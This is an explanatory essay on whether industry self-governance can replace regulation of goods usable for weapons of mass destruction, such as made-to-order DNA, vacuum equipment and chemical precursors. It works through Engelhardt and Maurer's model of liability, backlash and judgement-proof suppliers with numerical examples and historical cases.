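# Can private standards substitute for regulating technologies that could be used for weapons of mass destruction?

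## What private standards are and what it would mean for them to replace regulation

A private standard is a rule about conduct that firms or trade associations write and enforce themselves, without the force of law. Most concern ordinary matters such as electrical safety, the labelling of fish or the pay of coffee workers. A few concern weapons of mass destruction, because some civilian goods can also be used to build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and the seller may be the only party that sees the order. For instance, several companies that make DNA to order screen both orders and customers, and they began doing so when no law required it.

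Stephen Maurer, a public-policy scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, and Sebastian von Engelhardt, an economist then at the University of Jena in Germany, have used economics to try to answer whether rules of this kind could do what people normally expect governments to do. They ask what would make a profit-seeking firm want to take precautions, and what would let it force other firms to take them.

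### Goods that can help make a weapon

Such goods are usually called dual-use technology, meaning products or techniques with civilian uses that can also help make a weapon. European and American export rules define the term in much this way, by the nature of the item. Harris (2016), in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, points out that other definitions depend on the user and the setting instead. The difference matters to sellers, who can use a list of items to decide which orders to check more closely but need to know something about the customer to judge whether a given order is dangerous.

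Made-to-order DNA is the example Maurer has studied most closely. A customer sends a genetic sequence as a string of letters, and the supplier makes the molecule and ships it. Drug companies and universities buy it for research. Firms have sold it since 1999, and within a few years academic scientists had used it to make poliovirus and the 1918 influenza virus (Maurer 2017, *The New Self-Governance*).

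Vacuum equipment is a less obvious example of a technology with both civilian and weapons uses. A gas centrifuge, the usual machine for enriching uranium, spins its rotor in a vacuum, so an enrichment plant needs pumps and valves much like those in a computer chip factory. Chemical precursors, which are compounds used to make other chemicals, can also serve both purposes. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent for inks and dyes and a starting material for mustard gas.

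In all three trades, a supplier makes the product and a buyer uses it in its own research or production. Economic papers call these "upstream" and "downstream" firms. An attacker places an order as a buyer would, perhaps through a front company, and hopes it looks like all the others. The supplier's chance to stop him comes before it ships. How thoroughly it checks orders and customers is its precaution level, which the economists write as *r*. *Industry Self-Governance and National Security* (Engelhardt and Maurer 2012) builds its formal model on this relationship. The model leaves out thieves inside the buyer's laboratory, whom the supplier's checks would not stop, so even a perfect standard for suppliers closes only one route to a weapon.

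This danger arises as soon as a supplier offers the product, whereas the risk of ordinary industrial accidents grows roughly with a firm's sales. Maurer observes that a terrorist group needs to obtain the DNA only once, so a supplier cannot reduce the risk by selling less. Engelhardt and Maurer expect an intelligent adversary to go to whichever firm has the lowest standard. That makes this a weakest-link risk, in which the least careful supplier determines the danger for everybody.

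### Regulation, liability and private rules

A government can make suppliers careful by requiring precautions in advance, inspecting suppliers, and punishing those that fall short.

Liability leaves suppliers to choose their own checks but makes them pay if their product leads to a disaster, which gives them a reason to take care beforehand. Economists usually start from full liability, in which the supplier pays for all the harm. Real firms rarely face it. A small DNA company whose product led to an epidemic would be judgement-proof, meaning it would have too few assets to cover the damages a court could award.

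Under a private standard, other firms set the rule and the penalty is lost business. Maurer insists that this is still coercion, although it works only through profit and loss, never physical force. That distinction may matter little to a company, which has to close once it cannot cover its costs.

Some private standards do not force anyone to comply. A label can show shoppers which coffee comes from well-run farms, but they remain free to buy other coffee. A standard like this could not replace arms control, because an attacker would look for a seller who ignores it. To replace regulation, a private standard has to bind firms that would prefer not to follow it. In Maurer's account, the pressure usually comes from an anchor firm, a buyer so large that a supplier can hardly survive losing its orders.

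In practice these methods overlap. According to Engelhardt and Maurer, the United States government used its purchasing power to get Oerlikon Leybold Vacuum, a foreign maker of vacuum equipment, to screen its customers, and the company adopted the policy for all its business. The government was acting as a large customer would. Legislatures can also write a private rule into law, or create a safe harbour, a legal provision that protects a firm from lawsuits if it follows a stated standard.

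### Why governments find these goods hard to control

The case for relying on firms starts with the trouble governments have had controlling these technologies. Suppliers operate in many countries, and a national law binds only some of them. In the abstract to the second version of their paper, Engelhardt and Maurer call the global nature of these markets the main obstacle to both regulation and treaties. They also write in the first version that governments can take decades to negotiate a formal treaty and that weak states often cannot enforce one.

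Domestic rulemaking has been slow too. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials began to discuss what DNA companies should do about suspicious orders. They were still discussing it in 2007, when a small German trade association started to write its own standard. *Voluntary Weapons Control* (Van der Kley 2026) reports that the US government issued a screening framework in 2024, paused it in May 2025 for a revision due within 90 days, and had not published a replacement by March 2026.

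Officials also rely on industry for expertise they lack. CISSM (2023), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, writes that control is especially difficult now, partly because private firms drive innovation, often independently of government and in resistance to it, and partly because much of the new technology is intangible. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, describes an advisory committee of industry and government members with security clearances that meets quarterly to help the Commerce Department identify dual-use technologies and set the terms of export controls. Technologies also become harder to control as they spread. In the preface to Harris's volume, the physicist Robert Rosner notes that precision machine tools, once rare enough to control, are now commodity products that a well-funded terrorist group could afford.

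Private bodies look better on several of these counts, at least in theory. Maurer argues that they almost always act faster than governments, that their rules reach as far as the market does, and that industry nearly always knows more about which goals are achievable and how to keep the cost down. But although firms know what a check costs, governments hold the intelligence and police data about who is dangerous, which is van der Kley's main objection to leaving customer checks to companies. He adds that companies have a conflict of interest because customer information is commercially sensitive, and he wants governments to run the platforms that verify new DNA customers.

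Governments have not failed everywhere. Rosner calls it remarkable that there have been so few major violations of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 obliges its members to declare their production of listed precursors and accept inspections. Public control seems to be weakest over ordinary goods that are useful for a weapon only in combination. In support of this, a 2011 Federation of American Scientists study of self-regulation in the nuclear industry listed dual-use export controls among the greatest gaps in the system. To close that gap, it proposed a model compliance programme for companies to follow.

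### Older forms of self-governance

Industry has policed itself for a long time, and Maurer sorts the attempts made before the 1980s into three models.

One of them depends on the threat of government action. Officials either give a private rule the force of law or threaten to legislate if the industry does nothing. Political scientists call this the "shadow of hierarchy". Maurer doubts that it produces very independent private rules, because a government that cares enough to make the threat usually has firm ideas about what the rules should say, which leaves firms little to decide. The opposite worry seems just as serious for dual-use goods, since firms have no particular reason to fear regulation if officials are too divided or distracted to impose it.

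Another model arises in industries that need common technical rules to work well. In the nineteenth century American insurers did not know what factory owners were doing to prevent fires, so they drafted fire codes and hired inspectors. This led to Underwriters Laboratories, a private testing body. According to Maurer's *Self-Governance in Science*, manufacturers paid the laboratory's fees and insurers demanded its certificate, so it had to satisfy both, and firms without the certificate regularly lost market share. Governments wrote its standards into law only decades later. This is about as close as the older record comes to private standards replacing regulation. It worked because the insurers would have had to pay for the fires. Dual-use goods have no such natural enforcer, because a gene works equally well in a buyer's laboratory whether or not the supplier screened its other customers.

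The remaining model relies on the power of large firms over small ones. During the Great Depression, the members of the Fashion Originators' Guild of America, who produced 60 percent of the quality women's clothing sold in the United States, announced that they would stop selling to "unethical" retailers. At least 12,000 retailers complied, though more than half protested that the guild had coerced them. The guild also audited shops at random and held trials and appeals. In 1941 the Supreme Court struck the scheme down under antitrust law. The guild showed how strong private power can be, but the ruling still leaves it legally doubtful whether firms may act together to discipline others.

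In the guild's case, makers had power over shops. The global supply chains of the 1980s reversed this. Large Western retailers and manufacturers built worldwide networks to hold thousands of small suppliers to agreed prices and quality, and Maurer's central historical claim is that these networks can enforce nearly any behaviour. His simplest example is StarKist, then the largest tuna processor in the world, which feared that news of drowned dolphins would permanently put off shoppers and announced that it would buy only tuna caught by dolphin-safe methods. Its two main competitors followed almost at once, and the three together held 84 percent of American canned tuna sales. But in *Two Cheers for Industry Self-Governance*, a summary for general readers in The Regulatory Review, Maurer writes that self-governance seems to work only where customers are big and suppliers have high fixed costs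 and thin margins.

### When a private standard replaces regulation

A private standard substitutes for regulation only if it is strict enough, covers every supplier an attacker could use, and is obeyed.

Engelhardt and Maurer judge the strictness of a private standard against the level of precaution that a planner would choose after weighing all the costs and benefits to society, including the harm from a disaster. Existing law is a much easier test to pass. They correctly note that some manufacturers' rules are stronger than official American policy, but a rule can be stricter than a weak official guideline and still fall well short of what the danger warrants.

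Gaps in a private standard's coverage matter more for weapons than for tuna or food, because an attacker will look for suppliers the standard doesn't cover. By Maurer's account, European supermarkets' private safety rules were vigorous enough to persuade the European Union that formal regulation was unnecessary. By 2006, the scheme that large retailers had set up to approve such rules covered roughly 65 percent of the world's retail food sales. That is a success for food, because people who buy from the 65 percent eat more safely whatever happens in the rest of the market.

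Suppose ten firms sell a dangerous product. Nine of them would each catch a bad order 95 percent of the time, and the tenth checks nothing. An attacker who picks a firm at random has a 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86 percent, chance of being caught. If he knows which firm is lax, that chance falls to zero. If a refused order has no further consequences, he doesn't even need to know this, because he can keep trying firms until he reaches the lax one.

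The arithmetic is the same if the tenth firm has signed the standard but quietly ignores it, so the test should include compliance, and a long list of signatories proves little.

Public regulation should be judged by the same test, and it may not pass. The American framework of 2024 would have required screening only by companies that supplied federally funded organisations, which leaves out many sellers. A private standard might therefore fall short of an ideal regulator and still do better than the regulation actually on offer. It might also be useful alongside the law without being able to replace it. To be a substitute, it would have to work well enough that a government could safely stay out.

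### The works that make up the theory

Few works address this question directly. The main one is a 2012 working paper by Engelhardt and Maurer, which exists in two versions. They presented the first in Los Angeles in June 2012 and marked it "Work in Progress". One of its propositions has the note "formal proof to be added" in place of an argument. The second version, 21 pages long, went to the German Economic Association's annual conference in Göttingen later that year.

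Maurer then developed the ideas without the mathematics. His 2017 article in *Business and Politics* draws on six cases (coffee, tuna, fisheries, lumber, food and synthetic DNA) and adds a theory of the politics inside private standards bodies. His book *Self-Governance in Science* (Cambridge University Press) followed that November, with a longer history and chapters on law and legitimacy. The formal model remained a working paper, and the article still cited it as one five years later.

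Maurer also had ties to the industry that provided his best case. In 2009 he wrote a paper on how DNA firms screen orders with several co-authors, including Markus Fischer, the chief executive of the German supplier Entelechon. That gave him a knowledge of the industry's costs and disputes that few academics could match. It also means that much of the theory's evidence on weapons comes from someone who had worked with one side of the industry.

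## How liability and fear of a crackdown set the level of precaution

Engelhardt and Maurer begin their formal model by asking whether buyers who could have any standard they liked would choose one as strict as society needs. To set aside the problems of coverage and compliance at first, they let buyers set a single precaution level, *r*, for every supplier and assume that every supplier obeys it.

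Buyers have two selfish reasons to want strict checks. Suppliers charge more when they expect to pay for a disaster, so carelessness raises the prices buyers pay. A disaster may also bring a backlash of regulation or public outrage that shuts down or cripples a whole industry, buyers included. Engelhardt and Maurer work out in their first four propositions how much precaution these pressures produce, separately and together.

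### What a strict standard costs suppliers

The model has *m* identical suppliers and *n* identical buyers, who use the product in research. The buyers first choose *r*, and then the two sides trade until prices and quantities settle. Engelhardt and Maurer solve the model backwards. They find the prices and quantities that would result from each possible *r*, then work out which *r* the buyers would choose, knowing those results.

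A disaster has probability ρ(r), which falls as *r* rises, but by less each time. Finding out whether a customer's laboratory exists might stop many attackers, while the fiftieth check on the same customer would stop very few. A disaster costs society an amount *L*. Since all suppliers make the same checks, an attacker has no reason to prefer one of them, and the model has him pick at random. Each supplier then has a 1/*m* chance of being the source. Under full liability, each supplier's expected bill is

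ρ(r) × L / m

Ten suppliers facing a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster would each expect to pay $10 million.

The formula doesn't include sales, because an attacker needs to buy only once. Maurer points out that the risk from a malicious customer therefore behaves like a fixed cost, such as rent. A supplier that expects to pay $10 million has to recover $10,000 per order if it fills 1,000 orders, but only $100 if it fills 100,000. This makes suppliers need high sales volume even more, and large buyers can exploit that.

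ρ(r) also doesn't depend on the number of suppliers, which is more questionable. This is reasonable if an attacker gets only one try, but he may be able to go elsewhere after a refusal. If each of ten suppliers independently catches 95 percent of bad orders, his chance of success is 5 percent with one supplier and about 40 percent if he tries all ten. The model fits best where a refusal ends the attempt, for instance because the supplier reports the customer to the police.

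The extra checks in a stricter standard make each order more expensive to fill but reduce the supplier's expected bill for a disaster. If *L* is large enough, total cost first falls and then climbs as *r* rises, so one level of *r* minimizes it.

Buyers end up paying these costs. Engelhardt and Maurer assume that firms can freely enter and leave the supply business, so competition pushes the price down to marginal cost, the cost of filling one more order. Expected liability is a fixed cost, so it does not enter marginal cost directly. But if the price does not cover all their costs, some suppliers leave. Those that remain each fill more orders, which raises their marginal cost, and the price rises with it until it covers both the checks and the expected damages.

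### Full and partial liability

If courts make suppliers pay for all the harm and a disaster would cause no backlash, buyers choose exactly the standard a planner would choose (Proposition 1). The standard affects a buyer's profit only through the price of the product, so the buyer wants whichever *r* makes the price lowest. Under full liability, the price covers every cost the product imposes on society, including the expected harm to victims, so the *r* with the lowest price also has the lowest cost to society.

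How much buyers earn from their research makes no difference here, because low-margin firms want cheap DNA as much as high-margin firms do.

A simplified example, which is not from the paper, gives a sense of the sizes involved. Suppose that a disaster would cost $1 trillion and that *r* is the industry's spending on checks, in millions of dollars. Let the probability of a disaster be 1 percent divided by (1 + r). With no checks at all, the expected loss is 1 percent of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. In millions of dollars, the total cost to society is

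r + 10,000 / (1 + r)

and it is lowest at r = 99. The ninety-ninth million dollars of checks reduces the expected loss by about $1.01 million, and the hundredth reduces it by only $0.99 million, so it pays to stop there. The probability of a disaster is then 1 in 10,000. Under full liability the buyers pay for all this through the price, $99 million for checks and $100 million for expected damages, and they choose 99 too, because any other number makes the sum larger.

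Under Proposition 2, buyers choose too weak a standard when liability is incomplete and there is still no backlash. Engelhardt and Maurer omit the proof, but the reasoning is the same as before. If courts award damages for only part of the harm, only that part enters the price, which is then lowest at a smaller *r*.

If suppliers in the example expect to pay 1 percent of the harm, perhaps because they would go bankrupt long before paying the rest, the buyers minimise r + 100/(1 + r) and choose r = 9. Checks and expected damages together cost the industry $19 million, down from $199 million. The chance of a disaster is ten times higher, at 1 in 1,000, and the expected loss is $1 billion. Suppliers cover $10 million of that, and the victims bear the other $990 million.

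Liability has fallen to a hundredth of its former level, while precaution has fallen to about a tenth. That ratio comes from the formula for the probability, in which the first few million dollars spent on precaution account for most of the reduction. A different formula would give a different ratio, but precaution would still fall.

Bargaining power doesn't help in this case, because a supplier that never has to pay for a disaster can charge its customers less. Even a buyer that could dictate terms to the whole industry would have no financial reason to ask for a level of precaution above 9.

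### Why one firm's disaster can punish a whole industry

Company executives also often argue, according to Engelhardt and Maurer, that taking reasonable precautions now is better than suffering a backlash that could cripple or destroy their businesses. The paper lists genetically modified food, chemical plants, nuclear power and deep-water oil drilling as industries that have faced such a backlash.

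Authorities sometimes punish firms that did nothing wrong, partly because outsiders often can't tell which firms are careful. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) recall that the United States government could not establish which companies had filled the country's toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee to pay for the clean-up. Even when officials can tell firms apart, they may find one rule for everyone cheaper to run.

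Customers and investors also penalize companies for other companies' failures. News of contaminated spinach hurt sales of all salad products. Barnett and King also cite Jarrell and Peltzman's 1985 finding that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more market value than the company that issued the recall.

Engelhardt and Maurer go further and expect the response to a disaster to be out of proportion to the real risk. Officials may overregulate to avoid criticism, and voters may not know enough to judge how much regulation is right. A harsh response can also be rational, because when violations are hard to detect, the threat of very heavy punishment may be the only deterrent. Even without a new law, public outrage could force a well-known drug company to stop using a technology that was still legal.

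The model reduces all of this to one number, τ(r), the probability that the industry stays open. A stricter standard raises τ by making a disaster less likely. If a disaster would not lead to a shutdown, τ equals 1.

### What buyers leave out when they fear a shutdown

Take a drug company that buys DNA for a research project. The project costs *R*, including the price of the DNA, and has a probability σ of producing a new drug. The drug would be worth *W* to society. That figure includes the company's gain and also the gain to patients who would have paid more than the company charges. The company keeps a share η of *W*. Its expected profit, allowing for a possible shutdown, is

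τ(r) × [σηW − R]

Fear of backlash makes the company want a stricter standard than the one that makes DNA cheapest. It will accept more expensive DNA until the extra cost equals the value of the extra chance of keeping its profit. A planner would make the same comparison but count all of *W*, because patients also lose the drug if the industry closes. The company ignores the patients' loss, so it chooses too lax a standard.

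Proposition 3 states that even if suppliers pay for all the harm, buyers who face a backlash choose too weak a standard unless η equals 1.

For η to equal 1, the company would have to be a monopolist that charged every patient the most he would pay, which would leave patients no better off than if the drug did not exist. Real firms capture less than that, but the gap between the private standard and the best one shrinks as buyers' share of the value grows. Where several buyers compete in a market, their combined share is what counts. In the abstract to the later version of their paper, Engelhardt and Maurer present the convergence of the two standards when buyers have strong market power as one of their main results. Market power has this useful side effect in the model because a firm that takes more from its customers also has more to lose if it can no longer serve them, although economists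 usually treat market power as bad for consumers.

The example can also include a backlash. Suppose that a disaster always leads to a shutdown, as Engelhardt and Maurer assume later in the paper, and that the shutdown destroys another $1 trillion of value. The total loss doubles, and the best *r* rises from 99 to about 140. If suppliers pay for all the harm and buyers keep half of the value at risk, the buyers choose an *r* of about 121. That is about 19 too low, a modest gap compared with the one under weak liability.

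### Whether backlash makes up for weak liability

For weapons-related goods, though, liability is usually weak, so the most important case combines weak liability with the threat of a shutdown. Engelhardt and Maurer write that scholars, whom they do not name, "sometimes speculate" that the threat of backlash corrects the under-regulation that weak liability causes. On this optimistic view, a DNA company with few assets has little to fear from a lawsuit, but its customers have a great deal to fear from a ban on synthetic DNA and can make the company take precautions.

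Engelhardt and Maurer reject the idea that backlash can make up for weak liability. Their Proposition 4 holds that with incomplete liability, more backlash widens the gap between the best standard and the one that buyers demand. Backlash makes buyers want a stricter standard, but it raises the best standard by more. Their verbal argument is that weak liability leaves the victims' losses out of the price, and backlash adds a loss to consumers that buyers also ignore. They write that the optimists forget that the threat is real and that shutdowns will sometimes happen. In the later abstract, they conclude that backlash is never an adequate substitute for full liability "and even makes the situation worse".

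The verbal argument is not a proof. Backlash raises both the standard that buyers choose and the best standard, so the gap between them could widen or narrow, and Propositions 2 and 3 do not determine which rises faster. A proof would also need a new measure of welfare, because the paper's formula counts victims' losses only through the price, and under weak liability most of those losses are not reflected in the price.

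In the numerical example, buyers chose 9 without backlash and the best level was 99, a gap of 90. If a shutdown destroys another $1 trillion in value, the best level rises to about 140. Buyers who keep half of that value have $510 billion at stake (1 percent of the harm plus half of the lost value), so they choose about 70 and the gap narrows to 70. Buyers who keep only 1 percent of the value have $20 billion at stake, so they choose about 13 and the gap widens to about 127.

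| Suppliers pay | Shutdown destroys | Buyers keep | Best r | Buyers choose | Gap | Expected cost to society ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the harm | Nothing | – | 99 | 99 | 0 | 199 |
| 1% of the harm | Nothing | – | 99 | 9 | 90 | 1,009 |
| 1% of the harm | $1 trillion | 1% | 140 | 13 | 127 | 1,427 |
| 1% of the harm | $1 trillion | Half | 140 | 70 | 70 | 350 |
| 1% of the harm | $1 trillion | All of it | 140 | 99 | 41 | 299 |

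So whether Proposition 4 holds depends on how much of the lost value belongs to the buyers. In the example, the gap widens if buyers keep less than about a quarter of the value and narrows if they keep more.

A large enough shutdown can widen the gap between the precaution buyers choose and the best level. If the shutdown destroyed $10 trillion, buyers who kept half the value would choose about 223 against a best level of about 331, and the gap of 108 would be wider than with no backlash. Measured as a proportion of the best level, however, buyers' precaution improves with backlash whenever their share of the lost value is larger than the suppliers' share of the harm. With no backlash, buyers reach 9 percent of the best level. With a $1 trillion shutdown, they reach 50 percent if they keep half the value and still about 9 percent if they keep one hundredth of it.

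Making the situation worse could also mean leaving society worse off, which seems closer to what most people would mean by the phrase. A shutdown is pure waste in this model, but it seldom happens if the prospect of one makes disasters rare enough. The last column of the table adds spending on checks to the expected losses, including losses from the shutdown. With weak liability and no backlash, the total is about $1 billion. With backlash, it falls to $350 million if buyers keep half the value and rises to more than $1.4 billion if they keep 1 percent. Backlash leaves society better off if buyers keep more than about 3 percent, far below the 25 percent at which the gap begins to narrow.

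On these numbers, the threat of a backlash can do a lot of good where liability is weak, as long as buyers have a real stake in the product, so the optimists were partly right. But Engelhardt and Maurer are right that it doesn't fully replace liability. Even when buyers keep all the value, society's expected cost is $299 million, compared with $199 million under full liability and no backlash.

These results come from a simpler profit function than the paper's. Engelhardt and Maurer multiply the buyer's whole profit by the probability of survival, so a company that has to close also saves its research costs. In the example, the buyers just add up their expected losses. The simplification makes little difference when the chance of a disaster is at most 1 percent. The example also holds purchases fixed. In the paper, a stricter standard raises the price, so buyers order less and their research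 succeeds less often.

More importantly, the buyer in the paper stands to lose its profit after research costs, while the buyer in the example loses a flat share of the value. Suppose a project's expected value to society is $100 million, the company keeps half, and the research costs $30 million. A shutdown would cost the company $20 million and society $70 million, so the company's effective share is about 29 percent. A firm that seems to keep half of the value may therefore be close to the point where backlash stops narrowing the gap. Engelhardt and Maurer do not estimate η for drug companies or anyone else, so their model cannot show which side of that point real buyers are on.

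### A model in which shared punishment works

Baniak and Grajzl (2012) take a more favourable view of shared punishment than Engelhardt and Maurer. In *Equilibrium and Welfare in a Model of Torts with Industry Reputation Effects*, they model an industry in which one firm's accident damages every firm's reputation. They find that these reputation effects can substitute for a weak liability regime under some conditions but do harm under others.

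In the model, each firm decides for itself whether to buy a precaution that eliminates its risk. To illustrate the model's conditions with invented numbers, suppose a careless firm has a 1 percent chance of an accident that does $100 million of harm, and would expect to pay $20 million in damages if the accident happened. The precaution costs $500,000. It is worth buying for society because it prevents $1 million of expected harm, but it saves the firm only $200,000 in expected damages, so no firm buys it.

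Suppose an accident also costs every firm in the industry $40 million in lost business. The precaution then saves the firm that buys it another $400,000, for a total of $600,000, so every firm buys it. Shared punishment produces the best outcome despite weak liability. If the lost business were only $20 million per firm, the total saving would be $400,000, and again no firm would buy the precaution.

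The same pressure can make firms spend too much. If the precaution costs $1.5 million, more than the harm it prevents, but an accident would cost every firm $140 million in business, all of them still buy the precaution. This is wasteful when customers who leave the industry can easily find something as good elsewhere, because other firms then gain the business that these firms lose. Baniak and Grajzl include a parameter for the part of the lost business that is a loss to society.

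Much of the disagreement comes from how much a shutdown is assumed to destroy. Engelhardt and Maurer assume it destroys everything the buyers' products would have been worth. If drug companies could go back to older ways of getting DNA, a ban would destroy much less, the best standard would rise by less, and the buyers' fear would take them closer to it or even past it. The two models also treat precaution differently. Baniak and Grajzl make it a yes-or-no choice, so strong enough pressure leads firms to the right choice, while in Engelhardt and Maurer's model buyers can always take a little more precaution.

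Engelhardt and Maurer's model is also more favourable to private standards than Baniak and Grajzl's because its buyers choose one standard for the whole industry, so none of them can shirk. In Baniak and Grajzl's model, each firm considers the damage an accident would do to its own business but not to its rivals'. Some firms may also take precautions while others with the same costs do not, because each further accident loses the industry more business than the last. A precaution may therefore be worth taking when many other firms are careless but not once enough of them are careful. Fear of a backlash gives each firm a reason to care about how the others behave, but no way to act on that concern.

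The fear also varies among firms. Baniak and Grajzl quote earlier work by King, Lenox and Barnett, who argued that firms near the start of a production chain are less exposed to boycotts because the public rarely sees their products. This fits dual-use goods well, since few people could name a company that makes DNA or vacuum valves, but many could name the drug and electronics companies that buy from them. If the argument is right, buyers will usually fear a backlash more than suppliers do, as Engelhardt and Maurer assume in their model.

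King and his colleagues also suggested that concentrated industries may be able to use their market power to resist public pressure, which is evidence against Proposition 3. Large buyers with few competitors have more to lose in a shutdown, but they may also be better at preventing one, and a firm that expects to prevent a shutdown has less reason to pay for strict checks.

### What happened after Bhopal and Three Mile Island

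The chemical industry offers a test of whether one company's accident leads to punishment for the others. In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Managers at other chemical companies said at the time that the disaster had changed how the public saw the whole industry. According to a 1985 trade report, insurers were ready to treat any business that handled chemicals as if it were the Bhopal plant, even if its operations posed no danger to the public.

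Barnett and King tried to measure how Bhopal changed the effect of one firm's accident on the share prices of similar firms. They tracked the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations in the United States for five days after each of 92 industrial accidents between 1980 and 2000, leaving out Bhopal itself because it was so extreme. The firm that had the accident lost about 1 percent of its market value on average. Other firms in the same line of business lost an average of about 0.3 percent per accident before Bhopal and about 1.1 percent afterward.

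These are small effects from small accidents, most of which killed nobody. The effects explain only 1 or 2 percent of the movement in share prices, and Barnett and King say they cannot tell whether losses on this scale prompted the industry to act. Still, the results support the idea behind τ(r), because investors did mark down firms for other firms' mistakes, and marked them down much more after a catastrophe.

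The industry's response supports the theory less well. Its trade association set up the Responsible Care programme, which issued its first rules in late 1989. After that, an accident at one firm caused negligible losses to the others. Yet studies before Barnett and King's had found that member firms cut their pollution no faster than non-members. Barnett and King think the programme worked by providing information. Members opened their plants to local residents, warned them about risks, and helped each other respond when something went wrong, and the association spent millions on advertising.

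In Engelhardt and Maurer's model, firms can make a shutdown less likely only by raising *r*. The chemical firms seem to have found that they could do so more cheaply by making the public less alarmed by an accident. If reassurance costs less than safety, fear of a backlash may mostly produce reassurance. This reading has limits, because pollution is not the same as accident risk, and plant tours that calm people after a fire would do little to calm them after an epidemic that began with a mail-order gene.

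Firms that stayed out of Responsible Care also gained as much protection as firms that joined. Other firms' shares suffered less when a member had an accident than when a non-member did. But when another firm had an accident, members' shares held up no better than non-members'. A firm could therefore get much of the benefit without joining.

Nuclear power had its own crisis earlier, with the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. American regulators had still approved no new nuclear plants almost thirty years later, when Barnett and King were writing. After the accident, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose founding chairman drew the lesson that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

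Rees took the title of *Hostages of Each Other* from that remark. He describes an extraordinary transformation in the nuclear industry's safety standards, operations and management, and counts its self-regulation as a surprising success. So the fear of shared punishment seems to have changed how nuclear plants were run, while in chemicals it changed mainly how the public reacted to accidents. One likely reason is that nuclear operators needed a government licence and a public regulator oversaw their plants, while Responsible Care had no outside auditor to certify that members followed its rules. A chemical plant's neighbours therefore had to rely largely on what the company told them.

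## When suppliers escape paying for the harm

In the $1 trillion example, suppliers with weak liability expected to pay for only 1 percent of the harm. A company worth $10 billion could also pay for only 1 percent, even if the courts held it responsible for every death, because it can't pay more than it owns. This judgement-proof problem is unusually severe for dual-use goods because the worst harm they can do is so large.

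### What a firm has to lose

The standard account is *The Judgment Proof Problem* by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. Shavell (1986) points out that someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 judgment exactly like a $30,000 one, since he loses everything either way. A firm therefore weighs the cost of a precaution against the most it can lose, even if the harm could be much greater.

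Suppose that one company supplies the whole market, so that nobody shares its bill. As before, let the probability of a disaster be 1 percent divided by (1 + r), where *r* is spending on checks in millions of dollars. If the company's assets are *A* million dollars, and *A* is less than the harm, it minimises

r + 0.01 × A / (1 + r)

A company worth $10 billion spends $9 million on checks, the same amount the whole industry spent when it expected to pay 1 percent of the harm. A company worth $100 million minimises r + 1/(1 + r) and spends nothing, because the first $1 million of checks would reduce its expected loss by only $500,000.

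| Firm's assets | Spends on checks | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million or less | Nothing | 1 in 100 |
| $1 billion | $2 million | about 1 in 320 |
| $10 billion | $9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| $100 billion | $31 million | about 1 in 3,200 |
| $1 trillion | $99 million | 1 in 10,000 |

Shavell proves more generally that firms with assets below a certain threshold take no care to prevent harm, and that above it, care rises with wealth.

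Weak liability also draws too many firms into the business. With no checks, the $100 million company expects to lose $1 million in court, so it will open if it can earn more than that, even though the expected harm to everyone else is $10 billion. Because expected damages are a fixed cost, a firm that can't pay them in full can survive on fewer orders than full liability would allow, and it depends less on any one large buyer.

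These figures assume strict liability, under which a firm pays whenever its product caused the harm. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the court requires. Shavell finds that this gives firms a stronger incentive to take care, because a firm that takes enough escapes liability. If courts required $99 million of checks in the example, any firm worth more than about $250 billion would spend the full amount, even though a firm at that threshold could pay only a quarter of the harm. The $10 billion company would still spend $9 million, because its total expected cost would then be $19 million, less than the $99 million of required checks.

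MacMinn's *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (2002) argues that strict liability can lead to more care than negligence when precautions cost money, as screening does. Victims can't collect money the firm has spent on screening, which makes screening slightly cheaper for the firm. But the discount is only as large as the chance of a disaster, so here it is at most a cent on the dollar.

Engelhardt and Maurer report that small synthetic DNA companies consistently argued for higher standards, though they would have resisted them most if only ability to pay for harm mattered. They suggest that compliance costs grow in proportion to a company's revenue while executives' pay grows more slowly, so the head of a small firm can more easily act on personal convictions. Such convictions, which Shavell's model leaves out, could explain why some small firms pushed for higher standards, but the small firms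 that kept quiet may not share them.

### How firms come to have so little

Many suppliers are judgement-proof, meaning they have too few assets to pay damages, because they are young. A start-up that makes DNA may own only some machines, a lease and a few months' cash, even if its founders never meant to avoid lawsuits.

Limited liability means that shareholders normally lose no more than they put into a company, although courts occasionally disregard the company and pursue its owners, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. The law seldom requires owners to put in much. Shavell noted in 1986 that American states typically set no minimum capital for a new corporation, and that Kentucky had dropped a requirement of just $1,000.

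Large companies can deliberately make part of their business judgement-proof. A chemical group worth $50 billion might put its trade in precursors into a subsidiary with $50 million of assets. If the courts respect the separation, the group has no more to lose from that trade than a small firm would, and in the example it would spend nothing on checks. Owners can also finance a risky business with secured loans, which leaves less for accident victims because lenders with collateral usually collect first.

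However, a supplier would need hardly any of this manoeuvring to escape paying for a mass-casualty attack. If courts awarded $5 million for each death, an attack that killed 10,000 people would lead to claims of $50 billion, not counting injuries or lost business. An epidemic could kill many times that number. Very few companies could pay that much, and the typical supplier of DNA or vacuum valves is far smaller than those that could.

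Solvent firms may also pay much less than the harm they cause. Union Carbide settled the Bhopal claims in 1989 for $470 million. If all of that had gone to compensate for deaths, leaving nothing for the injured, it would have come to less than $160,000 per death, even at the lowest count of 3,000 deaths.

### Lawsuits or safety rules

Regulation doesn't depend on a firm's wealth the way liability does, since an inspector can stop a poor company from trading as easily as a rich one. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) gives four considerations for choosing between them: who knows more about the risk, whether firms can pay for the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

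Leaving precautions to the firm makes sense if it understands the danger better than officials do. But suppliers of dual-use goods know only their orders and costs, while governments hold the intelligence on who might attack. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows that a firm that underestimates the possible harm takes even less care than its limited assets alone would lead it to take.

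On ability to pay, the case for regulation is about as strong as it could be.

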